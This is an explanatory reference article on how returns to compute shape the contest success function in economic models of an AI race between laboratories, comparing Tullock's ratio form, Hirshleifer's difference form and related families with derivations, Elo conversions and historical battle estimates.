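# How returns to compute determine the contest success function in an AI race

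## Compute, capability and the chance of winning

Economic models of an AI race usually begin with a few laboratories that buy compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and compete for a prize only one can win, such as market dominance. These models need a contest success function, which gives each competitor's probability of winning as a function of every competitor's effort, which in an AI race is compute.

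If one laboratory has twice the compute of its only rival, its odds of winning might be two to one. The odds might instead depend on scale, so that a doubling hardly matters between two small laboratories but almost decides the race between two very large ones. Or any lead in compute might be enough to win. Economists have a standard function for each of these possibilities, and the choice among them changes what a model predicts about spending and about the effect of a cap on compute.

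### Three contest success functions

Write x₁ and x₂ for the two laboratories' compute and p₁ and p₂ for their probabilities of winning, so that p₁/p₂ is the first laboratory's odds. The best-known rule is the ratio form, or Tullock form:

p₁/p₂ = (x₁/x₂)^r

With r = 1, a laboratory's chance of winning is simply its share of all the compute, as if every chip were a lottery ticket. Only the ratio counts, so 2,000 units against 1,000 give the same odds as 2 against 1. In the difference form, or Hirshleifer form, the odds depend on the gap instead:

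p₁/p₂ = exp(k(x₁ − x₂))

Against a fixed rival, the probability of winning then follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Adding the same amount to both sides doesn't change the odds, but multiplying both by ten does. In the all-pay auction, the larger spender wins for certain, and a coin toss decides ties. The name comes from auctions in which the losers also pay their bids.

The table shows the larger laboratory's chance of winning under each rule, with r = 1 and k set so that a lead of 100 units gives odds of 2 to 1. The figures are this reference's own calculations.

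| Compute | Ratio form | Difference form | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 67% | 52% | 100% |
| 200 against 100 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 67% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 52% | 67% | 100% |
| 100 against 0 | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The ratio form and the difference form give the same odds at 200 against 100, but different odds once both sides scale up in proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, two laboratories with a constant two-to-one ratio would move from the second row of the table to the third in about twenty months. Their odds would stay at 2 to 1 under the ratio form but rise to about 1,000 to 1 under the difference form with k constant.

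The parameters r and k measure decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead changes the chance of winning. When either is zero, the contest is a lottery in which effort makes no difference, and as either grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. The two are not interchangeable, because r is a pure number while k is a rate per unit of compute, so the value of k depends on the units used to measure compute.

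### Where the two forms came from

The ratio form became widely known through research on rent-seeking, which is spending to capture a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, without producing anything new. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* dates Gordon Tullock's version of the rent-seeking game to papers of 1975 and 1980. *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock 2001), a reprint of the 1980 essay, argues that competitors need not spend the whole value of a prize in pursuing it. Most economists at the time of the original essay assumed that they do. *Contest Functions*, a survey of the field by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, traces the formula to a 1958 model of advertising, and contest functions in general to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work on how individuals choose among options.

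The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the difference form to the economics of conflict. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), he complained that the literature had ignored it altogether and raised two objections to Tullock's formula.

Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything. Yet nations sometimes surrender without a fight and keep something, because a victor finds it difficult to locate and carry off all the spoils. The difference form gives the passive side some chance of winning, as in the last row of the table.

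His other objection is that the ratio form is never steepest when the two sides are equal. In battle, Hirshleifer argued, the great gain comes when an army grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, so the probability of winning should rise most steeply at equality, as it does on the logistic curve. In the ratio form with r at or below 1, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before it. Even with r = 3 and a rival at 100 units, the steepest point comes at about 79 units, where the chance of winning is one in three. As evidence, Hirshleifer cited Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the curves are steepest close to equal strength, though not quite at it.

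How much of this carries over to AI laboratories? The first objection loses most of its force if x counts all the compute a laboratory has, since a laboratory with no compute has no system to enter. It comes back if x counts only what the laboratory adds during the race, on top of chips it already owns. The second is a factual claim about armies, and there is no obvious reason why training runs should obey it. Hirshleifer did not present the difference form as right everywhere, either. He expected the ratio form to suit an undifferentiated battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effect, and the difference form to suit fighting where the loser has refuges and the winner gets tired or distracted. (He went on to show that the two forms also lead to very different spending in equilibrium.)

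### Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths

Much of the evidence on how compute turns into wins comes from games and from head-to-head comparisons of AI systems, where researchers report strength on scales of their own. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, assigns each player a positive number, its strength, and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two strengths. A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 2 three times out of four. This has the same shape as a broad class of contest functions that Jia and colleagues call additive:

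p₁ = f(x₁) / (f(x₁) + f(x₂))

Here f(x) is the Bradley-Terry strength. Setting f(x) = x^r gives the ratio form, and f(x) = exp(kx) gives the difference form.

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, puts the same information on a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and in general:

p₁/p₂ = 10^((R₁ − R₂)/400)

where R is a player's rating. (In chess, where a draw counts as half a win, the formula predicts the average score.) A lead of 200 points therefore means odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76 percent chance. Going the other way, odds of 2 to 1 correspond to 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points.

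The conversion to Elo makes the two forms easy to recognise in data. Under the ratio form, every doubling of compute adds 120 × r Elo points, however much compute the laboratory already has, so Elo plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line. Under the difference form, every extra unit of compute adds about 174 × k points, so the line is straight when Elo is plotted against compute itself, and a doubling adds more points the more compute the laboratory already has.

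### From money to a winner

A contest success function combines several steps that link compute to the chance of winning. Compute x produces capability q(x), and the shape of this relationship is the returns curve. Luck also affects the outcome, since a training run may fail or a rival may stumble on a better method. The usual model therefore sets each laboratory's performance equal to its capability plus a random shock, and the laboratory with the higher performance wins the prize. The noise scale s measures how large the shocks typically are. Once each laboratory knows how its chance of winning responds to compute, it can weigh the prize V against the unit cost c and decide how much to buy.

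Jia and colleagues describe this performance-plus-noise construction and note that the "effort" in a contest may itself be the output of a production process with many inputs. This matters for an AI race because the form of the contest success function then depends on how compute translates into performance. Suppose the difference between the two laboratories' shocks follows a logistic distribution, as it does when the shocks are independent draws from the same type I extreme value distribution. Then a logarithmic returns curve produces the ratio form, a linear one produces the difference form, and a power law produces neither.

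"Compute" can refer to any of three quantities: the money a laboratory spends, the physical compute that money buys, or effective compute. Researchers measure physical compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs). Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a FLOP delivers, which depends on the quality of the algorithms and the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates algorithmic efficiency from hardware price performance, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the FLOP, a laboratory that adopts it triples its effective compute.

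The rate of that improvement is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

Whether better algorithms change the odds depends on the form of the contest success function. Suppose both laboratories adopt the same threefold improvement. Under the ratio form, the factor cancels and the odds stay the same. If the difference form holds in effective compute, the improvement raises the leader's odds. A laboratory with 1,100 units against 1,000 goes from a lead of 100 and odds of 2 to 1 to an effective lead of 300 and odds of 8 to 1, although neither side has bought more chips (this report's calculation, using k from the table). If only one laboratory has the better algorithms, the ratio form multiplies its odds by a fixed factor of 3^r.

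A figure for effective compute also means little without the reference algorithm and the scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models using the transformer, the design behind current systems, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So the efficiency multiplier grows with scale, at least among models with under 30 million parameters. For that reason, x stands for physical compute here, except where the text names effective compute.

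### A claim about technology

Each form rests on an assumption that could be false. The ratio form assumes that the odds between two laboratories would stay the same if both had ten times the compute, while the difference form assumes they would stay the same if both received the same additional data centre. Whether either assumption holds depends on how AI systems respond to compute, not on the modeller's taste.

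Sometimes the technology determines the form of the contest success function. Jia and colleagues review a result by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe about firms that buy independent research trials and enter their best design for a patent. Every trial is equally likely to be the best, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials, which is the ratio form with r = 1. This model may roughly fit a laboratory that uses its compute for many small, separate experiments, but it probably does not fit one that puts most of its compute into a single training run.

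More often, economists choose a form because it is convenient rather than because it fits a given contest. Jia and colleagues think the ratio form is likely popular because a function that doesn't depend on scale is easy to work with. They add that economists have used the logistic form less because, with it, several standard models have no equilibrium in which each side settles on one definite level of spending. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) likewise attributes the late arrival of rigorous work on the difference form partly to how hard the form is to analyze.

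Recent models of AI races mostly use the logistic curve, but they apply it to different quantities. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the probability of winning depends on the front-runner's lead in capability, and as technological uncertainty approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes certain to win. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use an example in which two firms divide a prize according to their levels of technology, which rise at a constant speed until a firm stops. They credit Tullock for the function, but their formula is the exponential one that Hirshleifer advocated. The two are easy to confuse because some authors use "logit" only for the exponential form, while others, including Hirshleifer, use it for the whole additive class.

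Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the difference form to the dates at which laboratories reach a milestone. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by the same factor, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half of their compute into research, and chose the factor so that the model would reproduce that share. The model's probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at the chosen value, 49 percent if the contest is half as decisive and 81 percent if it is twice as decisive.

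The choice of variable may matter even more than the choice of curve. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory that cuts the research share of its compute from 50 to 25 percent arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, which gives a rival still at 50 percent odds of about 1.36 to 1. A further cut to 12.5 percent adds another 4.5 months and multiplies the rival's odds by about 1.40 (this report's calculation from Gan's formulas). The first cut removes twice as much compute as the second, but both change the odds by nearly the same factor. A difference form in compute would give the first cut a much larger effect. The ratio form predicts that each halving changes the odds by the same factor, and it fits here with r a little under one half. A contest that follows Hirshleifer's difference form in arrival dates is therefore close to Tullock's ratio form in compute.

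## From the returns curve to the contest success function

Gan's model turns compute into arrival dates, and arrival dates into odds of winning. The same two steps work with capability in place of dates, by finding how much capability a compute budget produces and then how a gap in capability changes the odds. The result is a single formula that has both standard contest success functions as special cases. Figures and derivations below without a cited source are original to this reference.

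### The general formula

Let laboratory i's performance be

yᵢ = q(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where q(xᵢ) is the capability that its compute buys and εᵢ is luck. Laboratory 1 wins if y₁ > y₂, which is the same as ε₂ − ε₁ < q(x₁) − q(x₂). Its chance of winning is therefore the probability that its rival's advantage in luck is smaller than its own advantage in capability. If the difference in luck follows a logistic distribution with scale s, that probability is

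p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q(x₁) − q(x₂))/s))

Dividing by p₂ = 1 − p₁ and taking logarithms gives

ln(p₁/p₂) = (q(x₁) − q(x₂)) / s

The left-hand side is the log-odds. A capability gap equal to s gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 2s gives 7.4 to 1, or 88 percent. Any constant added to q cancels, so it doesn't matter where the capability scale starts. Doubling both q and s also leaves the odds unchanged, because only the capability gap relative to luck matters.

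A logistic difference usually comes from shocks that follow the type I extreme value distribution, or Gumbel distribution, a result Jia and colleagues credit to the economist Daniel McFadden. A Gumbel shock with scale s falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z/s)). The distribution is skewed to the right, so very good luck is more common than equally bad luck.

To see why two such shocks have a logistic difference, write d for the capability gap q(x₁) − q(x₂) and suppose that laboratory 1 draws the shock z. Its rival then falls short with probability exp(−exp(−(z + d)/s)). Now define u = exp(−z/s), which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. In terms of u, the rival falls short with probability exp(−u·exp(−d/s)), and averaging over all values of u gives

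p₁ = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u·exp(−d/s))·exp(−u) du = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

which is the logistic curve. A third or fourth laboratory only adds another factor of the same kind inside the integral, so the formula extends to any number of competitors:

pᵢ = exp(q(xᵢ)/s) / Σⱼ exp(q(xⱼ)/s)

The odds between any two laboratories don't depend on who else is in the race.

It would be natural to guess that shocks which are themselves independent and logistic would do just as well. They don't, because the difference between two independent logistic variables is not logistic. If each shock has scale 1, a capability gap of 2 gives odds of 3.9 to 1. Under the general formula, a gap five times as large would raise those odds to the fifth power, or about 860 to 1, but the true figure is about 2,450 to 1. "Logistic noise" therefore always describes the difference between two shocks here. (Normal shocks, and shocks that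 multiply capability instead of adding to it, need separate treatment.)

So far somebody always wins. In an AI race the prize may require a minimum level of performance that nobody reaches, and Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, work out what such a threshold does to Tullock's contest with r = 1. If X is the total compute of all the laboratories, then

pᵢ = (xᵢ/X) · (1 − exp(−X/T))

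where T is the compute at which a laboratory's most likely performance just meets the standard. The second factor is the chance that anyone wins at all. With 2 units against 1 and T = 3, the leader wins 42 percent of the time, the rival 21 percent and nobody 37 percent. The odds between the two are still 2 to 1. The same separation holds for any returns curve as long as the shocks are Gumbel (with exp(q(xᵢ)/s) in place of xᵢ), so a threshold changes whether the race has a winner without changing the form of the contest between the laboratories.

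### Logarithmic returns give the ratio form

Suppose every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, so that q(x) = a ln x. Then

ln(p₁/p₂) = (a ln x₁ − a ln x₂) / s

ln(p₁/p₂) = (a/s) · ln(x₁/x₂)

p₁/p₂ = (x₁/x₂)^(a/s)

This is Tullock's ratio form with r = a/s. Here a measures the returns to compute (a doubling adds 0.69a) and s measures luck, so r is a kind of signal-to-noise ratio. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) describes r as the inverse of the scale of the Gumbel noise, which is the special case a = 1. There is no reason to fix a at 1 for compute. A race can have a high r because luck plays a small part or because the returns to compute are high, and we can't tell which from the odds alone.

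Elo ratings avoid having to estimate a and s one at a time, because the Elo scale already measures capability in units of luck. Setting the Elo odds equal to the ratio-form odds gives

R₁ − R₂ = 400 · r · log₁₀(x₁/x₂)

A tenfold lead in compute is then worth 400r Elo points, so r equals the points gained per tenfold increase, divided by 400. If a system gains 200 points for every tenfold increase, r is 0.5, and a laboratory with twice its rival's compute wins about 59 percent of the time.

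Is there any reason to expect a logarithm? One possible mechanism is search. Drugov and colleagues describe an innovation contest, due to Fullerton and McAfee, in which a competitor draws many ideas at random and enters only the best. If one idea falls below z with probability H(z), the best of x ideas does so with probability H(z)^x. For Gumbel ideas with scale s,

[exp(−exp(−z/s))]^x = exp(−exp(−(z − s·ln x)/s))

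The best of x ideas therefore has the same distribution as a single idea, shifted upward by s ln x. That is a logarithmic returns curve with a = s, so r = 1, as in Baye and Hoppe's result for research trials.

In this model, how much ideas vary has no effect on the odds. Wider variation makes luck more important, but it also makes each extra draw more valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly. Widely varying research results are therefore not enough to show that a race is close to a lottery.

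The logarithm is also why a laboratory with no compute is certain to lose under Tullock's formula, the property that Hirshleifer disliked. As x approaches zero, ln x falls without limit, so no amount of luck can close the gap.

### Linear returns give the difference form

If each unit of compute adds the same capability as the one before, then q(x) = bx and

ln(p₁/p₂) = (bx₁ − bx₂) / s = (b/s)(x₁ − x₂)

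p₁/p₂ = exp((b/s)(x₁ − x₂))

This is Hirshleifer's difference form with k = b/s. Here a laboratory with no compute has a capability of zero, which is finite, so it can still win by luck.

Linear returns are a strong assumption for a resource that grows by powers of ten. If going from 1 to 10 units of compute adds 100 Elo points, going from 10 to 100 adds 1,000 and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 10,000. The assumption might be adequate for modeling a short race between laboratories of similar size, since almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, but probably not for modeling the same laboratories as their compute grows by several orders of magnitude.

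The literature also uses the name "difference form" for other functions. Jia and colleagues use it for contests in which the probability, rather than the log-odds, is a constant plus a difference between two functions of effort. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) uses it for contests that depend on the difference between "effective efforts". It notes that this family can be scale invariant, which Hirshleifer's formula never is. A theorem about difference-form contests may therefore not apply to the exponential formula used here.

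### Power-law returns give neither

Now let q(x) = bx^β, with β greater than zero. The log-odds are

ln(p₁/p₂) = (b/s)(x₁^β − x₂^β)

Multiply both budgets by t, and this becomes

(b/s)((t·x₁)^β − (t·x₂)^β) = t^β · (b/s)(x₁^β − x₂^β)

If returns to compute follow a power law with exponent β, multiplying both competitors' compute by t multiplies the log-odds of winning by t^β. In the ratio form, the log-odds would not change, so a power law cannot produce the ratio form.

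Adding the same amount D to both budgets changes the log-odds to (b/s)((x₁ + D)^β − (x₂ + D)^β). When β is below 1, the log-odds shrink, because the returns curve gets flatter as compute rises and the same gap in compute produces a smaller gap in capability. When β is above 1, they grow, and when β = 1, the linear case, they stay the same.

With a square-root curve (β = 0.5) and b/s = 2, a laboratory with 2 units against a rival's 1 has odds of 2.3 to 1. If both budgets grow tenfold, the odds rise to 13.7 to 1. If both instead grow by ten units, to 12 and 11, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1. A race with this curve becomes more decisive as the laboratories scale up in proportion, as in Hirshleifer's contest, but more slowly. A fixed gap matters less as both sides grow, as in Tullock's contest.

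Someone who finds a power law in data on AI systems needs to check whether it describes capability or Bradley-Terry strength before choosing a contest success function. Strength equals exp(q(x)/s), so capability on the scale used here is proportional to the logarithm of strength. If strength follows a power law in compute, the contest has the ratio form, but a power law in capability gives neither the ratio form nor the difference form. Jia and colleagues mention that economists also call Tullock's function the "power" form, because its Bradley-Terry strength is a power of effort, f(x) = x^r.

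### Scale and translation invariance

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, started from properties, or axioms, that a contest might have and proved which formulas satisfy them, without assuming anything about noise or returns. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, restates the main axioms. More effort must raise a competitor's chance of winning, and competitors who swap efforts must swap chances. The odds between any two competitors must be the same whether or not others take part. These requirements lead to the additive class of contest functions.

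The choice of one further axiom then determines the form. Under scale invariance, which Yu calls homogeneity, multiplying everyone's effort by the same number doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. This leads to the ratio form. Under translation invariance, adding the same amount to everyone's effort doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, which leads to the difference form.

Jia and colleagues remark that the two forms are "isomorphic" up to a logarithmic transformation. Replacing x with ln x in Hirshleifer's formula gives exp(k(ln x₁ − ln x₂)) = (x₁/x₂)^k, which is Tullock's. Multiplying compute by ten adds a constant to its logarithm, so scale invariance in compute is translation invariance in log compute. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the form of the same race merely because one measures compute in FLOP and the other in orders of magnitude.

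With logistic noise, the invariance axioms pin down the returns curve as well. Suppose the odds never change when both laboratories multiply their compute by t. Then for every t,

q(t·x₁) − q(t·x₂) = q(x₁) − q(x₂)

Differentiate with respect to t and set t = 1:

x₁·q′(x₁) − x₂·q′(x₂) = 0

Since x₁ and x₂ can take any values, x·q′(x) must equal the same constant a everywhere. Then q′(x) = a/x, and q(x) is a ln x plus a constant. The same steps for an added amount D give q′(x₁) = q′(x₂), so q is a straight line. Under logistic noise, therefore, only logarithmic returns produce the ratio form, and only linear returns produce the difference form.

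The noise assumption matters most when there are only two laboratories. Yu warns that the axiomatic proofs need at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two. One is a contest studied in *Linking Individual and Collective Contests through Noise Level and Sharing Rules* (Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis, 2017). With some probability, the prize is awarded by a lottery in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Otherwise, it goes to a contestant picked at random. If the two methods are equally likely, a laboratory with twice its rival's compute wins 58.3 percent of the time, regardless of how much compute they have in total.

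The contest is scale invariant, but no single r describes it. A two-to-one lead gives the same odds as the ratio form with r = 0.49, while a ten-to-one lead gives the same odds as the ratio form with r = 0.38. Even with an unlimited lead, the leader wins only 75 percent of the time. So evidence that only the ratio of compute matters in two-way races would not be enough to establish Tullock's formula.

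The result of a contest shouldn't depend on whether effort is counted in euros or dollars, so Balart and colleagues consider scale invariance essential whenever effort comes in units such as money or time. This favours the ratio form less than it seems to, because the difference form also predicts the same odds in any unit of compute, as long as k is converted along with x. The substantive restriction in scale invariance is that giving both sides ten times as many chips leaves the odds unchanged, and we can't tell from an argument about currencies whether that is true.

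### One family for all the cases

The logarithm, the straight line and the power law all belong to one family of returns curves:

q(x) = a(x^λ − 1)/λ

Statisticians call this the Box-Cox transformation. At λ = 1 it is a straight line, a(x − 1). For other positive values of λ it is the power law bx^β with β = λ and b = a/λ, apart from an additive constant. At λ = 0 the formula would divide zero by zero, but for small λ, x^λ is close to 1 + λ ln x, so the curve approaches a ln x as λ approaches 0.

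When λ is negative, returns saturate. As compute grows, x^λ shrinks towards zero and capability approaches a ceiling of a/|λ|.

The log-odds for the whole family are

ln(p₁/p₂) = (a/s)(x₁^λ − x₂^λ)/λ

with (a/s) ln(x₁/x₂) as the value at λ = 0.

In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009), the economist Sung-Ha Hwang arrived at the same family of contest functions from a different starting point. He asked what should happen to the odds in a fight of 2 soldiers against 1 when it becomes 1,001 against 1,000, or 2,000 against 1,000. The difference form keeps the odds the same in the first case, and the ratio form keeps them the same in the second. Hwang wanted a function that did not require choosing between the two forms in advance. In his formula, ρ corresponds to 1 − λ and κ to a/s. The formula equals the difference form at ρ = 0 and approaches the ratio form as ρ approaches 1.

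Hwang built the family around a practical question. If the weaker side adds one unit, how many units must the stronger side add to keep its odds? In the notation used here the answer is

(x₁/x₂)^(1 − λ)

To hold its odds steady, a laboratory with twice its rival's compute has to add two units of compute for each unit the rival adds if returns are logarithmic, one if they are linear, about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, and about 2.2 if the curve is mildly saturating (λ = −0.15). For a laboratory with a tenfold lead, the corresponding figures are 10, 1, 3.2 and 14. So λ also governs how much compute a leading laboratory has to add to keep its odds steady.

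In the journal version of *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, Hwang (2012) calls the defining property a "constant elasticity of augmentation". When the ratio of the two sides' resources rises by 1 percent, the number of units the stronger side must add rises by ρ percent, whatever the starting point.

### The local exponent

Tullock's r is easy to interpret. Contests that don't follow his formula have an equivalent number if their returns curve is smooth, but it changes with the scale of the race.

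Suppose laboratory 2 has compute x and laboratory 1 has slightly more, x(1 + δ). The capability gap is then about x·q′(x)·δ, so the log-odds are about (x·q′(x)/s)·δ. In a ratio-form contest they would be r·ln(1 + δ), which is about r·δ. The two agree if

r(x) = x·q′(x)/s

This is the local exponent. For the λ family, the slope is q′(x) = a·x^(λ − 1), and therefore

r(x) = (a/s)·x^λ

When λ = 0, the local exponent is a/s at every scale and the contest has the Tullock form. When λ is positive, the exponent grows by a factor of 10^λ for every tenfold increase in compute, so a given compute ratio has more effect on who wins as the race grows. When λ is negative, the exponent falls as compute grows, and the odds move towards even.

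The local exponent can be read as an elasticity. Balart and colleagues measure the noise in a contest by the percentage change in a competitor's chance of winning when it raises its effort by 1 percent, starting from equal efforts. In Tullock's contest with N competitors, this is r(N − 1)/N, or r/2 for two. For two laboratories with any returns curve, it is r(x)/2. A laboratory that goes from equality to a 1 percent lead therefore raises its chance of winning from 50 to 50.25 percent if the local exponent is 1, and to about 52.5 percent if it is 10.

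For larger leads the exponent varies between the two budgets, and the right number is its average over that stretch, taken on a logarithmic scale:

ln(p₁/p₂) = (average of r(x) between x₂ and x₁) · ln(x₁/x₂)

With linear returns and a/s = 1, for example, r(x) rises from 1 at one unit of compute to 2 at two units. Its logarithmic average over that range is 1.44, and multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives log-odds of 1, the same as the direct formula. Using the exponent at either end instead would give log-odds of 0.69 or 1.39.

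On a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute, r(x) is the slope at x, in points per tenfold increase, divided by 400. The plot is straight when λ = 0, bends upward when λ is positive and downward when it is negative. A researcher can read the local exponent off the plot without first choosing a formula for the curve. The plot doesn't show the exponent at scales beyond the data, which depends heavily on λ.

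### A two-to-one lead at different scales

The table gives the leader's chance of winning when a/s = 1. In the first three columns of results, the leader has twice its rival's compute. In the last column, the laboratories start with 2 and 1 units and each receive ten more.

| Returns curve | 2 against 1 | 20 against 10 | 200 against 100 | 12 against 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (λ = 1) | 73.1% | 99.995% | over 99.999% | 73.1% |
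| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 69.6% | 93.2% | 99.97% | 57.3% |
| Logarithmic (λ = 0) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 52.2% |
| Saturating (λ = −0.15) | 65.9% | 61.4% | 58.2% | 51.5% |

At 2 against 1, the four curves are hard to tell apart because the leader's chance of winning is between 66 and 73 percent under all of them. By the usual statistical standards, an observer would need well over a thousand such races to tell the linear curve from the square-root one, and more than 20,000 to tell the logarithmic curve from the saturating one. At ten times the scale, the leader's chance ranges from 61 percent to near certainty, depending on the curve. Data from small contests, or from contests of about the same size, are therefore of little use for estimating λ, even if they give very precise odds at that size.

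The unit of compute matters here, except in the logarithmic row. Since r(1) = a/s, setting a/s = 1 makes the local exponent 1 at one unit of compute, whatever the unit is. An estimate of a/s for a power-law curve is therefore meaningless without the unit. If one unit is a small research run, the third column of results describes a modest project. If one unit is the largest run of the year, that column describes a project that nobody has yet built.

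Saturation also limits the leader's chance of winning. Against a rival with 10 units of compute, a laboratory on the λ = −0.15 curve wins at most 99.1 percent of the time, even with unlimited compute. If the rival has 1,000 units, the limit is 91 percent. Under the logarithmic, square-root and linear curves, by contrast, enough compute brings the chance of winning arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

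A laboratory with no compute has some chance of winning whenever λ is positive. On the square-root curve, it beats a rival with one unit 12 percent of the time, but a rival with 10 units only about 0.2 percent. Hirshleifer argued that a passive side should keep some chance of winning, but every power law with a positive exponent meets this condition, so his argument doesn't favor his own formula over the others.

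### Chips that a laboratory already owns

Which row of the table applies can depend on what x counts. Suppose returns are logarithmic in a laboratory's total compute, but x covers only what it buys during the race, on top of an existing stock h. Then

q(x) = a ln(h + x)

and the local exponent is (a/s)·x/(h + x). It is close to zero when the purchases are small next to the stock, and it approaches a/s when they are much larger.

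Scale invariance fails in this case. In Yu's example, three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each starts with a bonus of one unit. With r = 1, the first contestant's chance is 3/6, or 50 percent. If everyone's effort doubles while the bonuses stay fixed, the chance becomes 5/9, or about 56 percent.

When purchases x are small relative to h, ln(h + x) is close to ln h + x/h, which is linear in x. The contest is then approximately Hirshleifer's in purchases, with k = a/(s·h), although it is exactly Tullock's in total compute. A laboratory that buys nothing keeps nearly even odds, since its old chips still run. The λ family doesn't contain this curve, so it is not the only way to connect the two forms. Chakravarty and Maharaj (2014), in *New contest success functions*, characterise another family that includes both, by requiring a mixture of scale and translation invariance.

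Counting total compute avoids the problem, as long as the old chips are as useful as the new ones. If they aren't, the analyst has to weight them, and an error in the weights will look like a departure from the ratio form.

### An estimate of λ from battles

Hwang estimated ρ from records of 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, with the number of soldiers as x. He randomly chose whether to record each battle from the winner's or the loser's side, and he controlled for the army and the war. His estimate of ρ was 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22, which corresponds to λ = −0.13. The 95 percent interval for λ runs from about −0.55 to 0.30. The ratio form is well inside this interval, but the difference form and the square root are outside it.

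The family as a whole fitted hardly better than the ratio form alone. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit in which higher is better, was −188.1, against −188.2 for the ratio form and −200.8 for the difference form. Hwang's tentative conclusion was that a function close to the ratio form describes these battles best. (His derivation covers ρ from 0 up to 1, so the point estimate lies slightly outside it, but the formula itself extends to larger values without difficulty.)

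Even where the ratio form fits, its exponent varies between periods. Hwang found r = 0.70 for the seventeenth century and r = 3.4 for 188 observations from the Second World War. At those values, a side with a two-to-one advantage wins 62 percent of battles in the first case and 91 percent in the second. Some of the difference may come from the measurements, because the later data record ratios of "combat power" rather than counts of soldiers. Hwang also could not test the difference form on the later data, because ratios alone cannot show whether anything else matters.

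Recorded battles are also not a random sample of possible contests, because commanders who expected to lose could sometimes avoid fighting. Battles that the larger force would have won easily may therefore be missing. Even if the estimate is right for soldiers, it is no reason to expect λ near zero for compute.

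## What the noise and the capability scale contribute

Hwang's estimate of λ and the derivations before it assumed that luck follows a logistic distribution. If luck follows a different distribution, the same returns curve leads to a different contest success function. The scale used to measure capability also matters, because the same systems can follow a logarithm on one scale and a power law on another. Figures and derivations without a named source are this reference's own.

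### Normal noise

Suppose performance is still capability plus luck, but each laboratory's shock follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such shocks is normal with standard deviation σ√2, so

p₁ = Φ((q(x₁) − q(x₂)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the probit form, which Jia and colleagues think economists use less than Tullock's because Φ has no simple formula. With logarithmic returns it becomes

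p₁ = Φ((a/(σ√2)) · ln(x₁/x₂))

Only the ratio of compute appears here, so multiplying both budgets by ten doesn't change either side's chance of winning. But the log-odds no longer rise in proportion to ln(x₁/x₂), so no single value of r fits every lead. Similarly, linear returns with normal noise give a function of the difference in compute, but it isn't Hirshleifer's function.

For any noise whose distribution doesn't depend on compute, the chance of winning is F(q(x₁) − q(x₂)), where F is an increasing function. The returns curve determines which pairs of budgets produce the same capability gap, and the noise determines the odds that go with each gap. (The proof that scale invariance requires logarithmic returns carries over to any strictly increasing F, because equal odds still imply equal gaps.)

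The table shows the leader's chance of winning for three kinds of noise. Returns are logarithmic, and the noise is scaled so that a two-to-one lead wins two times in three. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean.

| Difference in luck | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Tullock, r = 1) | 66.7% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
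| Normal | 66.7% | 80.6% | 92.4% | 99.8% |
| Cauchy | 66.7% | 77.3% | 84.7% | 91.9% |

Normal and logistic noise are almost impossible to tell apart for small leads. Even at ten to one, an observer would need nearly 3,000 races to distinguish them, and would have to know the two-to-one odds exactly. Jia and colleagues recount psychologists' attempts to decide between the two models. In 1965 Burke and Zinnes found that the normal model predicted three data sets considerably better, but a year later Hohle found that the logistic model fitted all six of his better. A 1983 survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data.

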